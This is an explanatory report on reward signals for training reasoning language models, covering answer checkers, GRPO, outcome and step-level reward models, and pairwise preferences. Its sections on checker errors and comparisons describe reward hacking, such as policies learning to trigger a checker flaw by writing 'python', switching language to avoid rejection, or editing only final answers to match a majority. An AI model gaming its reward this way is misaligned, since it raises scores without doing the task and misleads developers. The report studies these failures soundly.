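# Learning signals for reasoning quality: reward models, step-by-step supervision and inverse reinforcement learning

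## What there is to score in a chain of reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. The working and the answer together form a reasoning trace. A step is a part of the trace, usually a line or a paragraph, that a reader can judge separately, given what precedes it. After a model's first training on general text, developers improve its reasoning by scoring its traces or by showing it good ones. The scores and examples may come from an answer key, a human annotator, a second model acting as judge, or an expert who has solved the same problems. In this report, "teacher" means any of these sources.

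Anyone who sets out to do this must first decide what deserves a high score. "Good reasoning" can mean a right answer, correct steps, steps that bring the answer nearer, or work that looks like an expert's, and these come apart even in primary-school arithmetic. Pens cost £2 per pack of three. What do 12 pens cost after a 25% discount? A model might write any of these traces:

| Step | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
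|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 pens are 4 packs | 12 pens are 4 packs | 12 pens are 4 packs |
| 2 | 4 packs cost £8 | 4 packs cost £8 | 4 packs cost £8 |
| 3 | 25% of £8 is £2 | A pack costs £2, so the discount is £2 | 25% of £8 is £2 |
| 4 | £8 − £2 = £6 | £8 − £2 = £6 | £8 − £2 = £5 |

Trace A is sound. Trace B reaches £6 only because the price of one pack happens to equal the discount. For 24 pens, the same rule gives £14 instead of the correct £12. Trace C is sound until the last line, which contains a subtraction error.

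### How a model writes, and how training changes it

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and everything written so far. It then draws one at random according to these probabilities, so the same model can produce A on one attempt and C on the next.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from rewards, a policy is a rule that gives probabilities for what to do next in each situation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) applies these terms to language models in the usual way. The model is the policy, the prompt plus the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, treat a whole step as one action, which is more convenient for discussing reasoning. A reward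 is the number assigned to a trace. In the simplest arrangement, an answer checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The checker is a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs tests on it.

Supervised fine-tuning needs no reward at all. The developer collects solutions in advance, known as demonstrations, and adjusts the model to make their text more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training minimises

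$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. The model writes nothing of its own during this training. If A is the demonstration, the model becomes more likely to write A, and it gets no particular warning against C. In reinforcement learning the model writes the traces itself, the teacher scores them, and each update makes high-scoring traces more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

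Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations can produce very different results. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate city streets from written instructions. The training tasks used compass directions, and the test switched to left and right. Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on the switched task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. The task was narrow and its rules changed abruptly, so this is weak evidence against training on demonstrations in general. Developers commonly use both methods. For example, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1, its open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, on more than 100,000 reasoning samples before the main round of reinforcement learning.

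### Value, advantage and the pull of the reference model

A reward that arrives only at the end gives no direct information about which step earned it. Two further quantities help to spread the credit. Value is the expected final reward if a given policy continues from a given point. With a reward of 1 or 0, that is the chance of finishing with the right answer, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step in just this way, as the probability of a correct final answer given the problem and all the text up to that step. Advantage is the change that a step makes to the value:

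$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = V^\pi(s') - V^\pi(s).$$

Here $R$ is the final reward, $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next step, and $s'$ is the text with that step added. The advantage takes this simple form because there is no reward before the end and adding a step to a text has only one possible result.

Suppose that a policy solves the pen problem in 60% of its attempts. Its values along the three traces might run as follows (the numbers are invented):

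| | Before step 1 | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Trace B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Trace C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0 |

The third step of B has an advantage of +0.10 even though its arithmetic is wrong, because it gives the right number and most continuations from there end at £6. In C, nearly all the negative advantage is on the last line, at −0.95.

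Many training methods never compute values for single steps. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), described in *ExTra* (2026), samples several traces for the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each trace's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, reinforces a trace if it is positive and suppresses it if it is negative. If A, B and C form the group, their rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and their advantages are about +0.7, +0.7 and −1.4. B is reinforced as strongly as A, and the three sound lines of C are penalized along with the faulty fourth. Training on many problems can correct some of this, since B's rule earns no reward where the coincidence fails, but only if the problems are varied enough to include such cases.

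A policy under this kind of training drifts towards whatever earns reward, including flaws in the scoring. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

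The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the policy gives a trace a probability of 0.20 and the reference gave it 0.05, that trace contributes log 4, or about 1.4. A trace with almost no probability under the reference contributes far more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is weighted against the reward.

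The penalty's benefit is doubtful. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge that gave scores without reasoning first, at penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. All the resulting policies showed similar reward hacking, meaning they raised their scores without improving what the scores were meant to measure. The first judge rated them highly, but a stronger judge did not. The penalty may be unnecessary where the reward is more reliable. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO averaged 53.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with the penalty and 54.0% without it. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty to let the policy explore further during long runs with rewards that are harder to game.

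### Choosing among several attempts

A score is also useful without training the policy. Best-of-N sampling draws N solutions from the policy and keeps the one scored highest by a reward model, a model trained to predict how good a solution is. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$ and the scorer never mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, the chance of success is $1-(1-p)^N$, which Setlur and colleagues use as the ceiling for this method. For example, three attempts with a 40% chance each give a 78% chance of success. Real scorers fall short of that ceiling because they sometimes rank a wrong solution above a correct one.

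Majority voting needs no scorer. It takes the most common final answer, so £6 wins two to one among A, B and C. Its success depends on the policy giving the right answer more often than any single wrong one. With three independent attempts and only two possible answers, voting raises an accuracy of 60% to about 65% but lowers an accuracy of 40% to about 35%.

Some developers reward each trace for agreeing with the majority vote, which is attractive because it requires no answer key. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives a short proof of what can go wrong when this reward is combined with a KL penalty. The penalty adds up over every token that departs from the reference model, while the reward depends only on the final answer. The policy can therefore increase its reward with the least penalty by leaving the working unchanged and altering only the last few tokens to match the majority, which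 makes its answers unanimous without improving its reasoning.

### Four meanings of "good reasoning"

Each of the four qualities puts the pen traces in a different order.

| Quality | Order of the traces |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer | A and B level, then C |
| Valid steps | A, then B and C level with one bad step each |
| Progress over the first three steps | A and C level, then B |
| Resemblance to an expert who wrote A | A, then C, then B |

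A correct final answer is the easiest of these to check, and for many purposes it is what the user wants, but it is weak evidence about the reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score for answers alone cannot separate a system that reliably builds correct steps from one that exploits shortcuts. B is a simple example of such a shortcut, and real models produce similar traces on harder problems.

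Nwadike and colleagues require valid steps to be correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. B fails at its third step, since no rule of arithmetic ties a discount to the price of a pack, but its fourth step is a correct subtraction. C fails only at its fourth step. These requirements don't settle how to rank the two traces, because a teacher who counts bad steps will score them equally, while a teacher who records where the first error occurs will put C ahead.

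Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) divide this quality more finely in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the criteria in use. They distinguish validity, groundedness and coherence. A trace would lack groundedness if it read the price as £2 per pen, and A would lack coherence if it skipped its third line and subtracted £2 without saying where the figure came from. Coherence is the most subjective of these because readers differ on which steps can be left unstated. Annotators of one science dataset marked trivial steps as necessary, while annotators elsewhere marked the same sort of step as unnecessary.

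None of this establishes that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the written steps produced the answer. A model might reach £6 by some internal route and write A without using it. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish validity from faithfulness, which they propose testing by altering a step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes. Scoring the text of a trace rewards valid writing, so faithfulness needs a separate check.

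Progress is the same quantity as advantage. Lee and Hockenmaier use "utility" for the broader quality and find two meanings of it in the literature: a step is useful if it lies on a known solution path, or if it raises the chance of reaching the right answer. Over a complete trace, the second measure adds nothing to the answer check, because the advantages sum to the final reward minus the starting value. In the invented table, the sums are +0.40 for A, +0.40 for B and −0.60 for C, the same order as the answers. Progress does add information about how credit is distributed among the steps. The first three steps of C earn as much as those of A, and the false step in B also earns some credit. Setlur and colleagues accept giving credit to false steps because a policy may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer, but someone who wants to read and trust the trace may well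 not accept it. Progress also depends on the policy that continues the trace. A policy that never fails at arithmetic would have a value near 1 throughout, so its steps would show almost no progress.

A trace's resemblance score depends on which expert it is compared with. If the expert wrote A, trace C differs by a single digit and trace B by most of a line, so C scores higher even though its answer is wrong and B's is right. Another expert might take the discount first, making each pack £1.50 and four packs £6. That solution is just as good as A but shares little with it beyond the number of packs and the total. Most reasoning problems allow many paths, and scoring by resemblance penalizes every path the expert did not take. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer what the expert was aiming for, assuming that experts act to obtain a high reward.

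### What a signal asks of its teacher

The choice among these qualities is partly a choice of teacher, and three questions expose what each method demands.

The learning signal depends on the teacher. For the pen problem, an answer key contains only "£6". An annotator who marks each step gives four marks per trace. A judge who compares two traces gives one preference, and an expert provides a full solution without a score.

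How competent the teacher must be depends on the teacher's task. A clerk with the answer key can mark C wrong without knowing what a percentage is, although whoever wrote the key had to know. Finding fault with the third step of B takes more knowledge, because the number is right and only the reason is wrong. An expert has to be able to solve the problem outright. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that as tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, human evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors.

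Every method assumes something about how the teacher's errors behave, though the assumption is often unstated. If an annotator makes random mistakes, they largely cancel over thousands of labels, but errors shared by many labels do not. Suppose that most of a model's attempts misread the price as £2 per pen, reach £24, take off a quarter, and agree on £18. A majority vote then returns £18, and training on the vote makes the misreading more common. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more exposed to such correlated errors, and to exploitation by the policy, as it relies less on independent evidence. Exploitation is harder to plan for because the teacher's error rate then depends on what the policy learns to produce. A judge that wrongly approves one trace in a thousand looks excellent on ordinary traces, but reinforcement learning rewards the policy for producing more traces like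 that one.

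## Scoring whole solutions: answer checkers, outcome reward models and comparisons

The simplest way to score a solution is to give the whole solution one number. If there is an answer key, a program can assign that number. Otherwise, developers can train a reward model, either on solutions already marked right or wrong or on people's choices between pairs of solutions. All of these methods make mistakes, and the harm depends more on the pattern of the mistakes than on their number.

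### The answer checker as the reward

A checker for mathematics looks for the final answer, which the model usually has instructions to put in a box, strips off the formatting and compares the rest with the key. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they commonly run it with GRPO. In symbols, the advantage of trace $i$ in a group of $G$ traces with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ is

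$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

This is the rule that gave the unsound trace B of the pen problem the same +0.71 as the sound trace A.

Training then changes the policy so as to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big), \qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)},$$

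often minus a KL penalty. Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the traces, so every ratio $\rho_i$ starts at 1. If an update raises the probability of trace A from 0.20 to 0.24, its ratio is 1.2, and with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ there is nothing more to gain from A in this batch. The clip keeps one lucky group from dragging the policy a long way. A group whose traces all earn the same reward has advantages of zero, so the policy learns nothing from a problem that it always solves or never solves.

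GRPO's main advantage is that it needs fewer computing resources than the older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the value at each point in a trace. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the two methods on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning.

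The same paper made the combination of GRPO and an answer checker the standard recipe. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, from a model that had only general pretraining, without showing it any worked solutions. Each update used 32 questions with 16 traces apiece, for a total of about 5.3 million traces over 10,400 updates. Half the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the reasoning between the required tags. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with whole-number answers, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%.

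This reward did not cover readability, and R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, although this slightly reduced performance. The checker also limited the training questions. The answers to DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics questions are all numbers, expressions or equations, and the company left out proofs because it had no good way to tell whether they were correct.

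In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the recipe now underpins most open reasoning models, and Yang and colleagues call GRPO widely used. Its variants include DAPO, which discards groups in which every trace has the same reward, and Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation. The published experiments, however, cover a narrow range of models. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy, 44 use a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and few train a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

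Using a checker this way assumes that the answer key is correct and lists every acceptable answer, and that the program recognises those answers however the model writes them. For the pen problem, the program has to accept "£6.00" and "six pounds" as well as "£6".

### How often checkers get mathematics wrong

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on the output of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on one harder dataset. They also missed more of the right answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule.

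Many of the rejected answers appear to differ from the answer key only in format. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives a probability problem where the key has 448/15625 and the model wrote 0.028672, which is the same number. On 500 MATH problems, the rule-based checker in that study wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. A language model doing the same job made more errors of both kinds, wrongly rejecting 81 answers and wrongly accepting 168.

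*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measures false rejections without anyone having to adjudicate, by rewriting 4,990 answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so that any rejection is an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and adding a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause a rejection. Real models don't produce these variants in the same proportions, so the figures show which kinds of variants checkers wrongly reject, but not how often this happens in training.

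The audit also found a false acceptance that an average error rate would hide. One checker allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, presumably to account for rounding. It therefore rejects 9,000 when the answer is 9,001, but accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer that Xin tried at or above 10,000.

In an often-quoted result, *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a common checker were correct. This is a share of the rejected answers, while the 14% from Huang and colleagues is the share of correct answers that their checkers missed, so the two figures don't conflict. If a model is right 90% of the time and the checker misses 7% of its correct answers, about 39% of the rejections will be mistaken. This share grows as the model improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to reject.

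Sometimes the error is in the answer key. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined a dataset that earlier researchers had built from wrong answers to test whether a model could learn from them. At least 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. For 9.0% of the items, the problem had more than one valid answer and the key listed only some of them.

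### What checker errors do to training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors should do to GRPO. Suppose that a checker rejects a right trace with probability $\delta_{FN}$ and accepts a wrong one with probability $\delta_{FP}$. A right trace then earns $1-\delta_{FN}$ on average and a wrong one earns $\delta_{FP}$, so the gap that drives learning is

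$$J = 1-\delta_{FN}-\delta_{FP}.$$

A checker that rejects 14% of right answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones has $J = 0.85$. In the analysis, the policy improves when $J$ is above zero, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. As long as $J$ is above zero, the checker's errors slow learning but don't change its final result.

Experiments on Python problems reproduced the turning point at zero. The prediction about the end point is harder to rely on because real training runs are finite. In the figures Gupta and Joshi take from these experiments, clean training scored 20.8, while training at $J = 0.3$ scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

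At lower error rates the losses are small. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a study of exploration, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with a clean checker, 47.8% with 10% false rejections and 46.8% with 10% false acceptances. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that training on a coding task with error rates up to 20% gave results within about one point of clean training, although their confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

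Under GRPO, the effect of a checker's error depends on how it marks the other traces in the group. Take a hard problem on which one trace in a group of eight is right. If the checker rejects that trace, all eight earn 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update. If all eight are wrong and the checker accepts one, that trace gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so the largest update in the group favours a wrong solution. On an easy problem, a right trace that is rejected while the other seven are accepted gets −2.65. Xu and colleagues found that, early in training, their checker accepted no traces for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% when language models re-marked the same traces.

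All of this assumes that errors are random. If an error depends on something in the policy's own output, the policy can learn to trigger it, and the average error rate is then a poor guide. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by building specific faults into a checker for arithmetic problems. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A fault that the trigger set off only half the time did no such harm, because using the trigger didn't earn enough reward.

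Policies also adapt to false rejections. When a checker rejected answers written in English, the policy switched to Chinese. The switch counts as success under the reward, but an accuracy figure would not show this kind of side effect.

Errors in the answer key fall somewhere between random and exploitable. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a wrong key can reinforce only answers that the policy actually produces. If the key for the pen problem gave £417, hardly any trace would match it and the policy would learn little from the question. If the key gave £8, the price before the discount, many careless traces would match it and the policy would learn to leave out the discount.

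Zhu and Kang tested the worse case by using a model's own wrong answers as the answer key, after removing any that turned out to be right. With every answer in the key wrong, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model finished 8 to 10 points below the same model trained on clean data, about level with a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With 10% of the key wrong, it lost 1.5 points. Unmatched keys also seem to do more than waste data, since training on random whole numbers left the model worse than before training.

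Models vary greatly in how many wrong answers in the key they can tolerate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) likewise replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong one. In most settings, corrupting up to 30% of the key gave results close to clean training. Qwen tolerated 70% on MATH, while Llama, Meta's model family, degraded at 50%. Llama learned the wrong answers as readily as the right ones, so its training reward on MATH looked nearly the same at every level of corruption, and a developer watching only the reward curve would not have noticed the problem.

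The tolerance of Qwen models is suspicious. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised one Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points on a 500-problem MATH test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for other model families. Given the first 60% of each problem, the same Qwen model could reproduce the rest for more than half of the test, which suggests that the problems were in its training data. Researchers still disagree about the cause of the gains from random rewards, but robustness measured with this model on this test deserves little weight.

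The obvious fix is to recheck rejected answers. Huang and colleagues had a small language model check every answer that the rules rejected, which raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by 25.7%. They also tried models fine-tuned for checking. Some of these were better at telling right answers from wrong ones but were easier for the policy to fool. For a reward that must hold up over millions of attempts, I would rather use a checker that rejects some right answers than one that accepts nonsense.

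### Predicting correctness without a key

A checker can't score solutions to a new question without an answer key. An outcome reward model can, because it learns from marked solutions what correct ones look like. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI established this approach in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using GPT-3 models and GSM8K, a new set of 8,500 school math problems.

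They fine-tuned a model for two passes over the training problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. A program marked every solution by its final answer alone, and a second model, the verifier, learned to predict those marks. At test time they used best-of-N sampling: the first model wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and they kept the one the verifier scored highest. With this method a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, about the same gain as from a thirtyfold increase in model size.

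These results are now dated. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by naively extending their trend line, that fine-tuning alone would need a model with $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. In 2025 Huang and colleagues measured 88.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before doing any training of their own. The method is still used, and some of the early observations about it are still relevant. The verifier didn't help when training data were scarce, and a large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues also suspected that their verifiers often relied on rough cues instead of checking the work.

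The usual training loss for an outcome reward model, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give it, is the cross-entropy

$$-\big[\,\hat y\log r+(1-\hat y)\log(1-r)\,\big],$$

where $r$ is the predicted probability that the solution is right and $\hat y$ is the mark, 1 or 0. (Cobbe and colleagues used squared error and found that the choice hardly mattered.) Trace B of the pen problem has the mark 1. A model that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. A more perceptive model that notices the false step and gives it 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. Training thus penalises the reward model for seeing what is wrong with B.

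The method assumes that marks for answers track the quality of the reasoning. Whether they do depends heavily on how easy it is to be right by accident. GSM8K answers are numbers, and bad reasoning seldom produces the right one. Multiple-choice answers are easier to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the answer on 20% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It will guess right on a quarter of those, or another 20% of the total, so half of the solutions marked right will contain no sound reasoning. DeepSeek's training data for R1 included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options.

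A reward model can be less flawed than the marks it was trained on. In one hand-picked example from Cobbe and colleagues, the verifier gave a low score to a solution that had faulty reasoning but a right answer, and outcome-trained models can sometimes predict whether individual steps are correct. Most right-answer solutions in the training data are sound, so features of sound work help the model predict the marks. These features help less as lucky solutions become more common. The benefit may also not carry over to new material, since Liu and colleagues find that most reward models lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or even format of the traces changes.

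### Learning from comparisons

Some solutions have no final answer to mark. A proof or an explanation can be better or worse in many ways, and people find it hard to put a consistent number on the difference. Choosing the better of two is easier. The standard way to turn such choices into a reward is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every solution a score $r$ and takes the chance that an annotator prefers solution $a$ to solution $b$ to be

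$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 0.5 gives 62%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. To train the reward model, developers adjust its scores so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

over all the pairs. If the model puts the chosen solution 2 ahead, the loss is 0.13, and if it puts it 2 behind, the loss is 2.13. Only differences count. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so the model can learn that trace B is better than trace C without learning that both are unsound.

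The formula assumes that an annotator perceives the quality of each solution with some random error and picks whichever seems better. The annotator therefore errs often when two solutions are close in quality and hardly ever when they are far apart. The chance of a mistake depends only on this gap, so mistakes average out as comparisons accumulate. They are also the only evidence of how large the gap is, because an annotator who never erred would reveal only the order of the solutions.

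Now suppose that trace A deserves to score 2 higher than trace C, but annotators also like confident, fluent writing, and C's polished explanation is worth 3 to them. They will prefer A only 27% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model is fitted only to their choices, so it scores C higher by 1. Ten thousand more comparisons would only reduce the uncertainty in that estimate. A policy trained on this reward can gain more by sounding certain than by subtracting correctly, and sounding certain is probably easier to learn.

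The formula also cannot distinguish annotators who are indifferent from annotators who disagree strongly. If half of the annotators want every line of working and half want brevity, their choices average out to 50%, and the model scores the two styles as equally good for everyone.

The example with the polished explanation is invented, but there is evidence that errors of this type are the damaging ones. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments on learning from preferences in which errors tied to features of the compared behaviour badly degraded a leading method for handling noise. DeepSeek's precautions in training R1 also suggest that such errors matter. The company used comparisons to improve R1's helpfulness, not its reasoning, and had another language model judge them. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this model judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, because position could affect its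 choice, and the company balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers across the 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek also discarded pairs with nearly equal scores, where most random mistakes should occur under the Bradley–Terry model. Even so, it used the resulting reward only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### One score for thousands of tokens

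A whole-solution score arrives after the last token, whichever teacher supplies it. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write this as a reward of zero at every earlier point, and say that this makes credit hard to assign. GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage, so trace C's correct lines shared the penalty for its bad subtraction. When a long trace makes a mistake and later recovers, the mistake gets as much credit as the correction.

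Averaging over many traces can in principle sort this out, since a good step will appear more often in traces that succeed, but it can take a great many traces. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 200 traces with the step and 200 without it. If the step raises the chance only to 51%, it takes about 20,000 of each. R1-Zero's traces could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to twice that, so most single steps presumably had small effects, and few would recur in the same form often enough for their effects to be measured.

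Many versions of GRPO also introduce a length bias by dividing each trace's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong trace of 10,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong trace of 1,000 tokens gets, which encourages the model to write longer wrong traces. Dr. GRPO removes this division too.

PPO's value network is meant to solve the credit problem by estimating the chance of success at each point. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this gets harder as traces grow, because a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, which makes a partial trace a poor guide to the final answer. The same idea worked better for Cobbe and colleagues in 2021. Their verifier scored solutions more accurately when it was trained to predict the outcome after every token instead of only at the end, but their problems took only two to eight steps to solve.

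## Collecting step labels from human annotators

With a single mark per solution, trace B of the pen problem counts as a success and the three sound lines of trace C get no credit. Marking every step avoids both problems, provided that someone can do the marking. A model trained on such marks to score each step of a trace is called a process reward model. Two papers set the pattern for building one from human labels. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, used the school problems of GSM8K. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, used the competition problems of MATH and released its labels as the PRM800K dataset. Current models can solve most of the problems in both benchmarks, so the error rates in these papers are now useful only for comparing one kind of supervision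 with another. The human labels are less dated, since Yang and colleagues report that automatic labels can still be worse.

### Turning solutions into labels

Researchers first have to divide each solution into steps. Both teams had their models write one step per line, and Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on its own solutions that reached the right answer, solely to teach it this format. Other models break lines unpredictably. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts locate the errors in 3,400 solutions from twelve models. Some solutions were split into tiny fragments, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph, so the team deleted every line break and had another language model insert new ones.

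Choosing solutions to label at random wastes annotators' time on obvious blunders. Uesato and colleagues selected three solutions to each problem on which their fine-tuned model's majority vote was wrong. Lightman and colleagues looked for "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which their best process reward model so far rated highly despite a wrong final answer. The reward model must have scored at least one step in each of these incorrectly, so the labels were likely to be useful for training it. The team collected most of the data in ten rounds and retrained the reward model between rounds.

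Because of this selection, only 13% of the solutions from those rounds reached the right answer, so annotators rarely saw a lucky trace like B. A model trained on these labels has to learn to catch errors like the one in B's third step mostly from solutions that failed. Still, 74% of the labelled steps were correct, because even failing solutions usually begin well.

Annotators then need a definition of an error. Uesato and colleagues asked them to identify the first "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo before reaching the correct solution. Applying this definition takes considerable judgement, and a hurried annotator could let B's third step pass. The team also tried asking annotators to correct each bad step, but they often followed the reference solution too closely, even when the model had taken a different valid route.

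PRM800K labels each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable, easy to verify and moves the solution forward. A neutral step differs only in that it makes no progress, though annotators could also use this label for ambiguous cases. Everything else is negative. Annotators were told to reject even a correct step if checking it would take pencil and paper. A reward model trained on these labels therefore gives a score that combines a step's validity with how easy it is to check. If neutral steps count as bad, the score also partly reflects progress. How neutral steps were counted made little difference in practice, with 78.2% on the main test when they counted as good and 77.4% when they counted as bad.

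DeepMind showed its annotators a reference solution, while OpenAI showed its annotators only the final answer because a full solution might have biased them towards one path. Both teams screened their annotators. At DeepMind, 21 of 91 candidates passed a test of four solutions, and the team later discarded the work of four of those 21 because they disagreed too often with the others. OpenAI admitted only people who matched its researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions, and continued to mix test questions into their work afterwards.

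In both projects, annotators stopped at the first error. Lightman and colleagues did this to simplify the comparison with outcome supervision. Both kinds of label then show whether a solution contains a mistake, and step labels add only its location. The two kinds also take about the same effort, since anyone who judges a solution without an answer key has to look for its first mistake. Zheng and colleagues give a different reason, which is that correctness becomes hard to define after an error. If a step finds $x=2$ when the answer is $x=3$, the algebra that follows may be valid and still give a wrong result. Trace C gets the labels correct, correct, correct, wrong. Trace B gets correct, correct, wrong, and under OpenAI's scheme its last line, a valid subtraction, gets no label.

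Before adopting this procedure, OpenAI had annotators rate several alternatives for each step, and continued the solution from one they had approved. Some solutions kept getting longer, with reasonable steps that brought them no closer to an answer, and the team dropped the method after collecting about 5% of the labels.

### The training objective and the product score

Let $r_t$ be the reward model's probability that step $t$ is correct, given the problem and the text up to the end of that step. Let $c_t$ be the annotator's label, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and let $T$ be the first wrong step, or the last step if there is none. With two labels, training minimises

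$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,c_t\log r_t+(1-c_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\big].$$

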